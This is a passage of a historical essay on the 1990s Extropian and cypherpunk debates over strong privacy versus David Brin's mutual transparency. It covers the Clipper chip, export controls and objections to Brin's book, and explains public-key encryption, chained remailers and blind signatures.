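# Mutual Transparency or Strong Privacy: The 1990s Extropian and Cypherpunk Debate and Later Proposals for Universal Monitoring

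## The Extropians, the cypherpunks and the encryption disputes of the 1990s

During the 1990s, members of two overlapping internet communities, the Extropians and the cypherpunks, argued over how people could stay free once computers and cameras made surveillance cheap. Many put their hopes in strong privacy, which meant using technology to hide one's messages, payments and identity from everyone, including governments. The science-fiction writer David Brin proposed mutual transparency in *Wired* magazine in 1996, arguing that nobody could stop surveillance and that citizens should insist on watching the powerful in return. By 1998 some participants were asking whether monitoring everyone might be the only way to stop a lone person from causing a global catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the best-known version of that argument in 2019.

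### The Extropians

The Extropians were technology optimists, largely libertarian, who expected science to overcome aging, extend human intelligence and carry people into space. Their name comes from "extropy", the opposite of entropy. Max More, a philosopher from Bristol who had moved to Los Angeles, edited the magazine *Extropy* with a friend who wrote as T. O. Morrow. According to *The Extropian Creed*, an essay by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, the first issue had a print run of 50 copies in 1988, and the Extropians' e-mail list began in 1991. More and Morrow founded the Extropy Institute in 1992 and held its first conference in 1994, according to IEET's *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*. The movement was small, with about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people who read the list, according to McClellan (1995) in *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the British newspaper *The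 Observer*.

*The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996), the nearest thing the movement had to a creed, named five commitments: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. The last is a term from free-market economics for the order that arises from many voluntary exchanges without a central planner. More held that no group of experts could understand or control an economy, and he expected society to leave both democracy and authoritarianism behind for "a polycentric system of distributed power". He rejected coercion even when its defenders invoked the good of the whole. He favored "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies" but attacked environmentalists who issued "irresponsible doomsday predictions". Someone who accepted all of this had strong reasons to resist a global monitoring system, and some reason to distrust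 the forecasts of disaster that might justify one. Both subjects later came up on the movement's own mailing list.

Members also used the list to try out institutions. Perry Metzger, a programmer, started the list and soon handed it over. Its members set up a private legal code to limit personal attacks. A member could press charges, and anyone who received three warnings was barred from posting for one to three days. Traffic at the time was 150 to 300 messages a day, according to a member quoted in *Extropians Justice* (May, 1994). Tim May, a former Intel engineer who spent 19 months on the list, thought the code caused more quarrels than it settled because it gave people with a grudge a procedure to exploit.

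A second experiment put prices on reputations. On the Hawthorne Exchange, members used a play currency, the thorne, to trade shares in one another's names. The designers hoped that a high price would show that others trusted a person. This would provide some accountability without police or courts, in the sense that others could see what someone did and impose consequences for it. The exchange worked badly. May (1997), in *Experiments on Mailing Lists*, recalled that he drove up his own share price with his starting allotment, then paid another member $15 in real money for a large stock of unused thornes and used them to buy more shares. In an Extropians Digest (1993) dated 27 July, the programmer Hal Finney had already identified the weakness. He argued that nothing outside the market tied prices to reputations, so once the two diverged, traders would follow the prices and widen the gap.

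By the spring of 1994 the Extropians list had very little traffic. Wilson (1994), in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23*, forwarded a count of 24 messages between 23 May and 3 June. Tim May, who had left the list that January, blamed the decline on a new subscription fee. Early in 1997 he heard that the fee had been dropped and that volume had recovered to about 40 messages a day.

### The cypherpunks, and the people in both circles

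According to Anderson's *Cypherpunk Ethics*, the cypherpunks began in September 1992, when about 20 computer activists met in a Berkeley living room. They promoted strong encryption and tools for anonymity as protection against state power. May (1992) described the new group to the Extropians two months later in *Cypherpunks List*. He wrote that about a hundred people had subscribed to its mailing list, including journalists and a few readers at military addresses, and that "several Extropians" were active there.

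May predicted that untraceable messages and payments would put much of economic life beyond the reach of states, an outcome he called crypto-anarchy. Many cypherpunks did not share this forecast. May told the Extropians that the group included socialists and Marxists as well as libertarians, and *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* added that some members mainly wanted to take power away from multinational corporations. Eric Hughes, who organized the first meeting, came closer to their common view in *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* in March 1993, which described privacy as "the power to selectively reveal oneself to the world" and distinguished it from secrecy. Wanting privacy did not commit anyone to shielding officials. Anderson titles his introduction "Privacy for the Weak, Transparency for the Powerful", and Brin also wanted transparency for the powerful.

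Four people who matter to the later debate belonged to both circles.

- **Tim May** wrote much of the cypherpunks' doctrine and was a heavy poster on the Extropians list until January 1994.
- **Hal Finney** wrote an early anonymous remailer (a server that forwards e-mail without the sender's name) with Hughes. He also explained electronic cash to Extropians over seven pages of their magazine in early 1993, as *Digital Cash*, a history of the idea, relates.
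- **Nick Szabo**, a computer scientist, posted to the Extropians list in 1993. According to the same history, he went to Amsterdam to work for DigiCash, the company of the cryptographer David Chaum.
- **Wei Dai**, a cryptographer, came later. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* places him on the cypherpunks list from 1994 to 1996 and on the Extropians list from 1997 to 2003.

The overlap went beyond these four. McClellan met an Extropian, Romana Machado, who had released Stego, a free program that hides a message inside other data. In September 1996, Chislenko asked the cypherpunks which dates would suit them for the next Extropian conference (*CONF/ORG*, 1996). Arguments between "Extropians" and "cypherpunks" were therefore often among people who read both lists.

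### PGP, export controls and the Clipper chip

Until the 1970s, strong encryption was mostly confined to governments. During that decade, academic researchers published public-key cryptography, which let two strangers exchange secret messages without first meeting to agree on a key. The political scientist Thomas Rid (2016) dates the method's release for wide public use to June 1991, when the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program that brought it to personal computers.

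The United States classed strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a license to sell it abroad. PGP had spread abroad over the internet almost as soon as it was released, and federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years before closing the case in January 1996 without charges. The rules also pushed software companies towards weak products, because they could readily export only programs with short keys, commonly of 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and each further bit doubles the work of trying them all. In 1995 Finney published a message encrypted with the export version of Netscape's web browser and invited people to break it. Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, found the key in eight days with about 120 workstations. The following year the cypherpunks debated whether to send Netscape's stronger domestic version overseas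 as an act of civil disobedience. Metzger, the founder of the Extropians list, urged them to leave the company alone.

Export controls limited what Americans could sell to foreigners. The Clipper chip concerned their own telephones. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) announced it on 16 April of that year. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, had designed the chip under the two previous presidents, as a column in Communications of the ACM (1993) noted with some scorn for the agency's political sense. Clipper gave a telephone strong encryption and the government a way in. The arrangement, known as key escrow, worked like this:

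1. Each chip carried its own secret key. The government split a copy of that key in two and lodged the halves with two separate agencies.
2. For each call, the two telephones agreed on a temporary key and scrambled the conversation with it.
3. The chip also transmitted a short block of data containing its serial number and the temporary key, the latter locked with the chip's own secret key.
4. Police with legal authority to tap the line would read the serial number, obtain both halves of the chip's key, unlock the temporary key and listen.

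Supporters saw this as preserving an existing power, since courts already authorized wiretaps. The cypherpunks saw it as one-way surveillance built into the equipment, because officials could decrypt citizens' calls but citizens could not inspect the cipher, which the NSA kept classified.

A day after the announcement, the PRIVACY Forum (1993), an e-mail digest, put out a special issue that included a call for public debate. On 18 April Finney (1993), in *IMPORTANT!*, gave the Extropians a calmer reading of the plan than most. He doubted that the government meant to outlaw other encryption and thought it wanted Clipper to become the standard by default, with the telephone company AT&T selling the first models before any rival existed. A secure telephone is useless unless the person at the other end has a compatible one, so the first standard would be hard to dislodge. If Clipper did not become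 the standard, Finney expected a ban on selling competing devices, which would leave hobbyists free to build their own. He might then be able to speak securely with Tim May, but "not to Mom and Dad". Legal permission to encrypt therefore did not address his concern, which was privacy for most people.

May (1993) was more hostile in *The Clipper Chip*, which forwarded a technical summary by Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who supported the scheme. He praised the summary's clarity but called the device "the Wiretap Chip" and Denning a wicked witch. By 30 May the dispute had reached the front of *The Washington Post*'s Sunday business section. In *Chipping Away at Privacy?*, Mintz and Schwartz (1993) described it as a widening debate over the government's right to eavesdrop.

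Few people bought the Clipper telephones, and in 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, showed that a user could forge the block of data the police depended on and still have the encryption. The government then proposed other forms of key escrow, and it did not lift most of the export controls until 2000. So the cypherpunks were still fighting the government, and had good reason to think they could win, when Brin argued in his article at the end of 1996 that hiding would not protect them.

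### Cameras and databases

Encryption protects messages in transit but does not hide people on the street, where surveillance was growing with much less resistance. Bournemouth, on the English south coast, installed street cameras in 1985. Such schemes multiplied after 1993, when shopping-center cameras recorded two boys leading away the toddler James Bulger, whom they then murdered, and the British government began paying towns to install more cameras. In the United States, Baltimore began a police-linked camera scheme downtown in 1996. Video equipment was getting smaller and cheaper every year, so private owners could be expected to install cameras too.

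Commercial records were the other source of concern. Chaum had warned in 1985 of a "dossier society" in which computers would infer people's habits, movements and associations from ordinary purchases. In 1990 the software company Lotus and the credit bureau Equifax announced a set of compact discs with marketing profiles of some 120 million Americans. They withdrew the product early the next year after about 30,000 people complained, but the companies that held such records kept them.

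Some Extropians were thinking about surveillance well before Brin's article. In an Extropians Digest (1993) dated 17 July, Robin Hanson, later an economist, asked the list to name the biggest problems that coming technologies would bring. His own suggestions included "heavy state monitoring", world government, runaway self-copying machines, "destabilizing weapons" and genocide by bioweapon. Hanson did not connect these items, but the later proposals for universal monitoring would treat the first two as something people might have to accept to avoid the others.

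### What survives of the lists

The public archive of the Extropians list begins in July 1996, five months before the first exchange over Brin's article, and runs to 2003, with a successor list after that. It holds roughly 130,000 messages by about 2,000 authors. The list was private for its first five years, and members could not forward a message without its author's permission. Freeman (1996), in *History/archive of list*, concluded that anything of value from those years was "essentially lost", since publishing it would require consent from a great many people. He granted that privacy had given members some confidence that their employers would not hear what they said, but he doubted that this was the reason for the rule. More (1996), in *Re: History/archive of list*, replied that it had been one consideration.

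The early postings to the Extropians list were not all lost. More (1996), in *Re: is there an archive for the extropians?*, told the list that no archive of the early years existed. Eight days later More (1996), in *Re: Old Extropians Archives*, wrote that he had almost all the postings, mostly on floppy disks, and backed Hanson's plan for volunteers to gather permissions. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, still compared the supposed loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria, and More (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, replied that he and at least a couple of others had the messages. A few digests from July and August 1993 are now online, evidently from More's copies. The notes to a *cypherpunk mailing list archive parser* also report Extropian messages mixed in with the cypherpunk ones, which is how Finney's letter on Clipper survives. A collector who writes as Deku-shrub has assembled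 most issues of the magazine from 1988 to 1996.

The cypherpunks' record is much fuller. cryptoanarchy.wiki's *Cypherpunks Mailing List Archive* runs from the founding in 1992 to early 1999, and a forum notice, *psa archive of cypherpunks toad com*, gives the location of a separate set at MIT covering April 1993 to August 2002. The messages up to 1998 number more than 98,000.

These archives are good evidence of who made an argument, when, and what reply it got, but poor evidence of what a movement believed. About 200 of the at least 1,000 people who posted to the cypherpunks list wrote most of its messages, and readers who never posted left no trace. The Extropians list also selected for agreement. In *Re: Snipe Snipe Snipe*, McFadzean (1996), the list manager, reposted a welcome message that described the list "not as a forum for debating the basics" and quoted Finney's advice that arguing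 there for the benefits of government wasted everyone's time. A shortage of messages defending state surveillance is therefore weak evidence of how persuasive the case for it was, because the people most likely to make that case had been told to go elsewhere. Because most of the Extropians list's messages from 1991 to 1996 are in private hands, the earliest surviving statement of an idea there may also come years after someone on the list first proposed it.

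## David Brin's case for mutual transparency

David Brin trained as a physicist and made his living as a novelist. His science-fiction novel *Earth* (1989) described a future in which people could not keep secrets and despised those who tried. He argued for openness in a *Wired* article in December 1996 and expanded the argument to eleven chapters in *The Transparent Society* (1998). The book's first chapter, "The Challenge of an Open Society", reuses much of the article, including its central example and most of its reasoning.

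### Two cities full of cameras

Brin asked his readers to imagine two cities ten or twenty years in the future. Both have tiny cameras on every lamppost and rooftop, and street crime has almost vanished. In one city the cameras send their pictures to police headquarters, where officers use image-processing software to look for offenses, or perhaps for unwelcome opinions. In the other, any citizen can call up the picture from any camera on a wristwatch television. A woman walking at night checks that nobody is waiting around the corner, and a parent finds a child who has wandered off. A police officer arresting a teenage shoplifter carefully follows the rules because she knows strangers may be watching.

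The two cities have the same equipment and differ only in who may use it. In the open city, homes stay private and the law keeps cameras out of some indoor places, but citizens can look into police headquarters, including the room where officers control the cameras. This access matters because if the public could see only the streets, citizens would be watching one another while the police remained out of sight.

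Brin left many questions about the open city unanswered, including whether convicted felons should have access to the cameras, whether anyone might search a crowd for a particular face, and how households would keep out flying cameras the size of a wasp. He conceded that the allegory might be a "gross oversimplification" and said he would find it hard to get used to living in either city.

### The argument

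Sullivan (1997), in *Transparent Society*, who had read the book in manuscript, told the Extropians list that it was less a logical argument than an attempt to change how people thought. Even so, a definite line of reasoning lies behind the two cities:

1. Cameras and databases will spread whatever the law says.
2. Privacy laws will restrain ordinary people but not the rich, the police or the technically skilled.
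3. Freedom has historically rested on accountability, including that of the most powerful people and institutions.
4. People must therefore choose between one-way surveillance and mutual transparency.

Brin supported the forecast about cameras mainly with British examples. The town of King's Lynn had put up sixty cameras, and he reported that crime in and near the watched areas fell to one seventieth of its former level. By 1998 Britain had more than 300,000 cameras. In the United States, the price of a camera disguised as a household object fell from $2,500 to $399 by the end of 1997, and one Californian firm was selling 500 to 1,000 a month, largely to parents who wanted to check on babysitters. Brin repeated the crime figures without asking how much crime had moved to other streets, but his forecast depended only on cheap cameras and a public that believed in them. He was less certain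 that access to the cameras would be open, writing that "the jury is still out" on that question.

To support his claim about privacy laws, Brin liked to cite the novelist Robert Heinlein's prediction that they would only "make the bugs smaller". In *Akademos*, a 1998 summary of the book, he added a stronger reason. People can check that they know something far more easily than they can check that someone else does not. A citizen with a right to see the police cameras can test that right by looking, but cannot test a report that the police have dismantled their cameras. Brin imagined the residents of the police-run city believing such a report. He also pointed to American credit companies, which the law barred from keeping bankruptcy records for more than seven years. They had begun shipping the old records to data havens abroad. This example shows that privacy laws can be evaded, but not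 that they achieve nothing, since the companies had to go to some trouble to get around this one.

Brin began his historical argument with the idea that criticism is the only reliable cure for error. Leaders hate criticism, so the public has to force it on them. He noted that nearly every new Latin American state of the early nineteenth century copied the constitutional checks and balances of the United States, and that none stayed consistently free. He credited the difference to a popular habit of suspecting authority. In his account, science, courts, elections and markets all work best when everyone involved has fair access to information. Robin Hanson, who had asked the Extropians about dangerous technologies in 1993, gave Brin a list of problems that arise when one side knows more than the other, including wars, lawsuits and heavy-handed policing.

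Several readers doubted that exposure does as much as this history suggests. McCluskey, in *Comments on David Brin's book The Transparent Society*, pointed out that large parts of the population had openly supported slavery, apartheid and the burning of witches. He added that politicians still reward campaign donors with favors such as sugar import quotas after the press has reported the arrangement, because each person harmed loses too little to change their vote. In *Unmasked Society*, a February 1997 interview by Stentz, Brin suggested that early exposure of the Nazi Party's secrets would have stopped Hitler where a law protecting his victims would have failed. Franson (2001), in a review also titled *The Transparent Society*, replied that Hitler had set out his aims in *Mein Kampf* and in public speeches, and that this openness had helped him win power.

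Someone also has to interpret recordings and act on them. Stentz mentioned the Los Angeles police officers whom a jury acquitted even though a bystander had filmed them beating Rodney King. In *EIV. Truths to Power* (2005), Dale Carrico discussed a fable from Brin's book about a kingdom of blind people who depend on a sighted few. The few, who gained their sight by eating a bitter fruit, have begun to lie, and a girl tells everyone else to eat the fruit and look for themselves. Carrico objected that Brin treated seeing as though everyone who looked would agree on what they saw. Brin had written that fifty cameras at the Kennedy assassination would have settled the arguments about it, and Carrico asked who would have owned them.

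These objections leave Brin with good grounds for saying that accountability requires openness, and weaker grounds for saying that openness produces accountability. He accepted part of this himself. The summary of his eighth chapter says that under some conditions transparency will fail to deliver accountability, and that secrecy may then be the only hope for the "little guy". (The security analyst Bruce Schneier later objected that the same information is worth more to people who already have power, which Brin, in *In Defense of a Transparent Society*, disputed.)

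The conclusion also depends on there being only two options. A country might put up many cameras and still limit how long anyone keeps the recordings, or what an employer may do with them. Brin wrote that the two cities "do appear to be our only options", but elsewhere in the chapter he described the more modest aim of correcting a debate in which almost everyone proposed reducing the flow of information and hardly anyone proposed increasing it. On this reading, openness is the default and anyone who wants secrecy has to justify it, which does not require a choice between the two cities.

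### Privacy and secrecy

In December 1996, Finney told the Extropians list that Brin thought privacy was evil, and Brin protested that this was "diametrically opposed" to what he believed. The book shows that Brin did value what he called essential privacy, meaning the home and the intimacy a person shares with a few others, but he rejected a supposed right to act against other people anonymously. He objected to secrecy because it could hide things that others had good reason to see.

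Brin also ranked accountability above privacy. He called privacy "a highly desirable product of liberty", which free citizens could demand and would probably get, but he thought accountability was what kept them free. If people had to give up one, he would have them give up privacy, because a free people could win some of it back. Without accountability, they could no longer see what their rulers were doing and might lose both. He expected to avoid so stark a choice.

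Brin proposed deciding particular cases by asking how much harm a piece of information might plausibly do if someone released it unfairly. By this test, the addresses of shelters for battered women and the records of psychiatric patients should stay secret. A shopper's choice of salad dressing could be as public as the color of a sweater. Brin did not consider dislike of exposure a sufficient reason for secrecy, because anyone who claims a right to keep a secret also claims a right to deny knowledge to others.

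The test is sensible, but it may protect more secrets than Brin intended. McCluskey asked how safe it would be, in much of the United States, for a child to admit to being a clone. He also imagined an artificial intelligence with a claim to human rights that might need to do business anonymously because workers feared its competition. In both cases disclosure would be harmful only because other people are intolerant, but the harm is plausible and could be severe. If such harm counts, members of any unpopular group could claim secrecy, and Brin's exceptions would become much broader.

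Brin used the label "strong privacy" for everyone who hoped to protect freedom by restricting information. The label grouped the American Civil Liberties Union and Europe's privacy regulators with May and Finney, who wanted to rely on technology and saw little value in regulators. He admitted that it simplified a wide range of views. He thought his opponents tended to want privacy for themselves and accountability for everyone else, and he saw the same tendency in government. The FBI wanted to keep its ability to tap encrypted calls, while federal officials often stalled when citizens requested documents under the Freedom of Information Act. Brin therefore had some sympathy with critics of the Clipper chip, who complained that its information would flow in only one direction.

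### How watching is supposed to restrain the watchers

Brin used a restaurant analogy to answer the worry that citizens who can see everything would stare at one another all day. People in a crowded restaurant seldom stare at other tables, partly out of courtesy and partly because the other diners would catch them. If the authorities tried to prevent staring by ordering restaurants to put paper screens between the tables, a peeper could poke a small hole in a screen and stare without risk. Brin concluded that privacy may depend on accountability, and that people protect it better by catching peeping toms than by putting up barriers.

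The mechanism works only if people can tell who is looking at them. They can in a restaurant, but they can't see someone watching a street camera from home. Brin recognized this problem and wondered whether people would eventually run search programs "to alert the watched about the watchers". He also quoted Kevin Kelly of *Wired*, who wanted "more knowledge about who's watching you". The open city would therefore need a public record of who had viewed each camera, as well as public access to the cameras.

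Such a record would help with Franson's question of how to distinguish a stalker from a kindly stranger keeping an eye on a lonely street, because it would show if one viewer followed the same person night after night. McCluskey's example is harder to address. He described a diner who sweeps a private camera across the whole room and watches the recording later at home. Nobody feels singled out, and the only people likely to notice are doing the same thing.

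Brin told Stentz that gossips, like tyrants, need to meddle in other people's affairs while preventing others from seeing their own. He thought this made them vulnerable to mutual transparency, which would expose their failings too, and he wrote in the book that there was "no greater weapon against the intolerant". McCluskey replied that the threat of exposure works only when both sides have about equally serious secrets, which is rarely true in the cases that most worry defenders of privacy.

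Christine Peterson, who ran a technology think tank called the Foresight Institute, found a similar problem with the law in *Nowhere to Hide?*, her largely favorable review for Reason. Brin expected that general openness would show everyone to be guilty of something, which would discourage prosecutions and eventually lead to better laws. Peterson thought this might well happen in the long run, but in the meantime officials enforced the law unevenly and people could break it without knowing. She had recently had to tell a friend that possessing his decorative walking stick, which had a small sword inside, was a felony in California.

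If no law can keep tiny cameras off the streets, a law probably could not keep them out of bedrooms or polling booths either. Franson feared that cameras in polling booths would end the secret ballot. Brin replied that people should concentrate on catching intruders, since they could not ban the devices. Ordinary households would then have to find a camera the size of an insect and trace its owner. Brin hoped that open access to technology would enable them to do this, but he did not show that the tools for finding cameras would improve as fast as the cameras.

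### Brin's proposals

Brin offered some suggestions, though he wrote that his was "not a book of grand prescriptions". He insisted that no government, police force or company should monopolize surveillance. He wanted citizens to share access to public cameras and be able to watch the officials who used them. He supported freedom of information laws and open meetings, and he praised the manufacturer Jack Stack for letting all his employees see the company's accounts. He favored gradual change because economists had warned that opening information unevenly would give one side an unfair advantage during the transition. He accepted privacy laws as a last resort.

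Brin offered other ideas mainly to show that alternatives to secrecy existed. He told Stentz that the law might let a company collect every citizen's telephone number if it published the home numbers of its top fifty officers. He immediately added that he was not offering such ideas as "ideal answers", and complained that hardly anyone tried such solutions.

Brin raised a tax on encryption as a supposition, but some readers took it for a proposal. According to McCluskey, Brin introduced the idea on page 250 with the words "Suppose there were a small but real cost or penalty to encryption", and gave a tax or tariff as a possible form. Sullivan told the Extropians list in November 1997 that Brin did "suggest an encryption tax", while stressing that Brin did not want to ban encryption. Peterson listed the tax among the book's few policy suggestions and called it dubious. It would have been very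 hard to enforce. A list member writing as Mark pointed out that an encrypted message looks just like random bytes, so a tax collector could not tell which someone had sent. McCluskey added that programmers in several countries had written dozens of mail programs and were unlikely to rewrite them all to collect an American tax.

Sullivan also reported a plan for a standard system of pseudonyms that would reveal their users' identities after "20 years, or something". Sullivan was recalling the number loosely from the manuscript, and Brin was evidently not attached to it. The table of contents of the published book describes its section on pseudonyms more cautiously, as possible "ways to attain legitimate benefits of anonymity, without the drawbacks". By 2016 Brin had a different version, in which companies would rent out pseudonyms and others could trace a user only if he used one to harm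 somebody. This later scheme would expose only wrongdoers, rather than everyone after a fixed term, but someone would need the authority to decide who the wrongdoers are.

The book was more moderate about encryption than its reputation suggests. In the summary of the eighth chapter, Brin allowed that people in an open society would still need encryption and anonymity at times, and would have good reason to keep some matters deeply private. Brin (2005), in *David Brin on transparency, sousveillance and reciprocal accountability*, also disowned some of his more enthusiastic followers, writing that the most radical version of transparency went beyond what he had in mind. He meant the engineer Steve Mann, who encouraged citizens to carry cameras and film those in authority, and whose movement Brin found somewhat creepy.

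### Terrorism in the book

The book mentions terrorists with weapons of mass destruction in a passage on page 206 that later became well known. *David Brin's transparency page* reprints it. Brin asked readers to imagine that the men who bombed the World Trade Center in 1993 had brought down both towers and killed tens of thousands, or that terrorists had devastated a city with a nuclear weapon or a plague. He then asked how the public would react if the FBI presented evidence, true or not, that encrypted messages had kept it from preventing the attack. He expected the FBI to ask for new powers.

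In this passage, Brin was warning about a political danger, that a frightened public would hand the government one-way surveillance. He did not argue that people should accept transparency because it would stop the attack. Sullivan took the lesson to be that it was wise to compromise with public fears before a disaster. After the attacks of September 2001, the passage seemed prophetic to some readers. It anticipated the political reaction, but it does not include a plan for finding a terrorist.

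Peterson came closer to such an argument in her review. She cited the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had released the nerve gas sarin, and wrote that chemical and biological weapons were becoming smaller, cheaper and easier to hide. Governments had once been able to look for weapons factories from the air, but now a group that claimed to be starting a company in a garage might be making weapons there. She concluded that arms control and personal privacy were "blurring together". Brin's final chapters dealt with the security of civilization as a whole, but they chiefly addressed the old danger of rulers who hide their mistakes until it is too late to correct them.

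In *Transparent Privacy*, an interview by Shane Peterson (2004) for *Government Technology*, Brin said that police and intelligence agencies should try to anticipate attacks and should have good tools for doing so, under close public supervision. Sooner or later they would fail, he said, as they had in 2001, and a free society would then depend on the resilience of ordinary citizens. He rejected the idea that people had to trade freedom for safety. His view is reasonable for attacks that a society can survive, but it gives little guidance about an attack that would leave nobody to recover, which some Extropians had begun to discuss by 1998.

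### Conformity and the majority

More than a year before the book came out, Beth Givens, director of the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse in San Diego, objected in Stentz's article that watching officials does not stop a majority from bullying people who are merely different. She said mutual transparency assumed a much more tolerant society than the existing one, and would not restrain people who thought they had nothing to hide and enjoyed policing their neighbors.

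Brin replied in the book that openness had made America more tolerant, and that gay people had won far more acceptance by coming out than by hiding. McCluskey thought Brin had the order of events wrong. In his view, attitudes to sex had already begun to relax, which made it safer to come out, and coming out then forced half-tolerant people to choose a side. If he was right, the same openness could be disastrous for a group whose neighbors had not yet begun to grow more tolerant. The history fits both accounts, since each step towards openness may have made the next one safer. But only Brin's account gives a reason to expose people before others have become tolerant of them.

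The book's ninth chapter considers how a transparent society might go wrong. Brin (2013), in *Questions I am frequently asked about…*, recalled that one danger was an oppressive majority like the one in Ray Bradbury's novel *Fahrenheit 451*. He took comfort from the previous fifty years, in which he thought the public had judged each unfamiliar group by whether it was mean. In his view, people came to accept harmless groups as they learned more about them, while greater exposure to the Ku Klux Klan only made them dislike it more. However, the majority decides who counts as mean. The workers in McCluskey's example, who feared losing their jobs to an intelligent program, would easily have seen it as a threat.

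In 2014 Brin returned to the subject because of Dave Eggers's novel *The Circle*, in which millions of people pester one another to share everything. He wrote that this would never happen because "your neighbors would hate it just as much as you", and they would use transparency themselves to catch the voyeurs and tell them to back off. This repeats his restaurant argument, which works well against a nosy minority but does not help someone whose neighbors mostly agree that his habits are their business.

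Two years later Brin conceded the point. He called lawful bullying by a majority the "most difficult quandary" he had faced on the subject, and said transparency alone could not solve it. Busybodies who stay within the law have no crime to hide, so exposing them does not stop them. He also did not want laws restricting what people could look at. He therefore added a social norm that people should leave one another alone when nobody is being harmed, forgive old embarrassments, and treat gossipy bullying as worse than most of what gossips talk about. He believed young people were already moving toward this norm, though he admitted that some national leaders were pushing against it.

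This answer is more candid than the earlier ones, and it changes the argument. In the first chapter of his book, Brin had written that philosophers had urged people to behave better for millennia, with poor results, and that accountability worked where preaching alone had failed. He still relies on accountability to restrain corrupt officials, who fear punishment, but his remedy for intolerant neighbors depends on their accepting a moral rule. People who do not fit in would have to give up their privacy before they knew whether their neighbors would follow that rule.

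## The cypherpunk case for strong encryption

Brin thought that people who tried to hide would lose to those with more money or better technicians. The cypherpunks relied on cryptography, which they believed was different because its mathematics worked as well for a student as for an intelligence agency. In *Protecting Privacy with Electronic Cash*, Finney explained the approach to the Extropians in 1993 as three tools that build on one another. Public-key encryption hides the contents of a message, anonymous remailers hide who is writing to whom, and digital cash hides who is paying whom. David Chaum had designed the remailers and digital cash.

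Finney preferred these tools to privacy laws because he expected the government to enforce such laws badly and exempt itself from them. He doubted that the tax authorities would ever stop matching databases to catch evaders. Brin had much the same opinion of privacy laws, but he argued for mutual transparency rather than strong privacy.

### Public-key encryption

A traditional cipher needs a shared secret key, and someone has to deliver it safely. Governments can afford couriers with briefcases chained to their wrists. Most people cannot, as the economist Friedman, in *Will Encryption Protect Privacy and Make Government Obsolete?*, a talk he gave in Oakland in April 2001, pointed out. Public-key encryption works without the courier:

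1. Alice's computer generates two very large numbers with a mathematical relationship between them. One is her public key and the other her secret key.
2. She gives the public key to everyone and the secret key to nobody.
3. Bob encrypts a message to her with the public key.
4. Only the secret key will decrypt it. Bob himself cannot recover the message if he deletes his copy.

These calculations are slow, so in practice Bob's program encrypts the message with an ordinary single-key cipher and uses Alice's public key only to encrypt that cipher's short key, as Friedman explained in *A World of Strong Privacy* (1996).

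Someone tapping the line learns that Bob wrote to Alice, when, and roughly how long the message was, but not what it said. This protection depends on Bob having Alice's real key. An eavesdropper who has given him a different key can read each message and pass it on. To prevent this, an organization that both of them trust usually checks Alice's passport and signs a statement of her public key.

That signature uses the same pair of keys in reverse. Alice encrypts a message with her secret key, and anyone can decrypt it with her public key. Nobody else could have produced the message, so it must have come from her. A person can therefore sign everything with a key that has no legal name attached and build a reputation under a pseudonym. Friedman imagined practicing law this way without a license. If the bar association wrote to ask him to come in and face arrest, he would throw the message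 away, because the association would not know which continent he was on.

### Chained remailers

Encryption leaves the addresses visible, but a remailer strips off the sender's. One remailer is only as trustworthy as its operator, so Chaum proposed sending each message through several, with a layer of encryption for each. Friedman (2002), in *Future Imperfect*, wrote out what a sender would transmit to the first of three remailers. If [M, K] means "M encrypted with key K", the package is:

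[[[[M, Kr] + Er, K3] + E3, K2] + E2, K1]

Here K1, K2 and K3 are the remailers' public keys, E2 and E3 are the second and third remailers' addresses, and Kr and Er are the recipient's key and address. The first remailer removes the outer layer, finds E2 and sends the rest there. The second does the same with E3, and the third finds Er and delivers a message that only the recipient can read.

The first operator knows who sent the package but not its final destination, the third knows the destination but not the sender, and the second knows neither. All three would have to cooperate to trace the message. A user can also encrypt his own address with a remailer's key and attach the result, so that strangers can reply without learning who he is.

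A spy who taps the whole network has a better chance. He can't match incoming and outgoing messages by their appearance, because removing a layer of encryption changes it completely, but he can match them by timing if a remailer receives one message and sends one out a few seconds later. This is harder when traffic is heavy, and Friedman assumed a remailer handling 6,000 messages a minute. May (1994), in *Crypto Anarchy and Virtual Communities*, counted about 20 cypherpunk remailers in operation and admitted that they were "far from ideal" versions of Chaum's design. They probably gave good protection against an employer or a local police force, and less against the NSA. They also could not hide that someone was using them, which would attract attention until many people did.

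A simpler service in Finland, run by Johan Helsingius, used no encryption and depended on his honesty. May thought its location put it beyond the reach of most countries' courts. But in 1995 the Finnish police made Helsingius reveal one user's address after a complaint from the Church of Scientology, and he closed the service the next year.

### Digital cash and blind signatures

Paying by check or credit card would undo all this work, so the cypherpunks needed money that left no trail. A digital banknote is a number with a bank's signature on it. Anyone can check the signature with the bank's public key, and nobody can forge it. Since anyone can copy a number, the bank keeps a list of spent serial numbers and refuses to accept one twice. But a bank that writes the serial numbers can also record who withdrew each note.

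Chaum solved this with the blind signature, which lets a bank sign a number it has not seen. Finney left the mathematics out of his article as too complex, but it fits in a few lines. In the RSA system, the bank publishes two numbers, n and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. Each calculation keeps only the remainder after division by n. The three numbers are chosen so that raising any number to the power e, and then raising the result to the power d, gives back the original number.

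1. Alice picks a serial number m and a random number r. She sends the bank m × r^e.
2. The bank takes a dollar from her account and raises what she sent to the power d. The result is m^d × r.
3. Alice divides by r. She now has m^d, which is the bank's signature on m.
4. She pays a shop with m and m^d. The shop raises m^d to the power e, checks that it gets m, and sends both numbers to the bank, which checks that nobody has spent m before.

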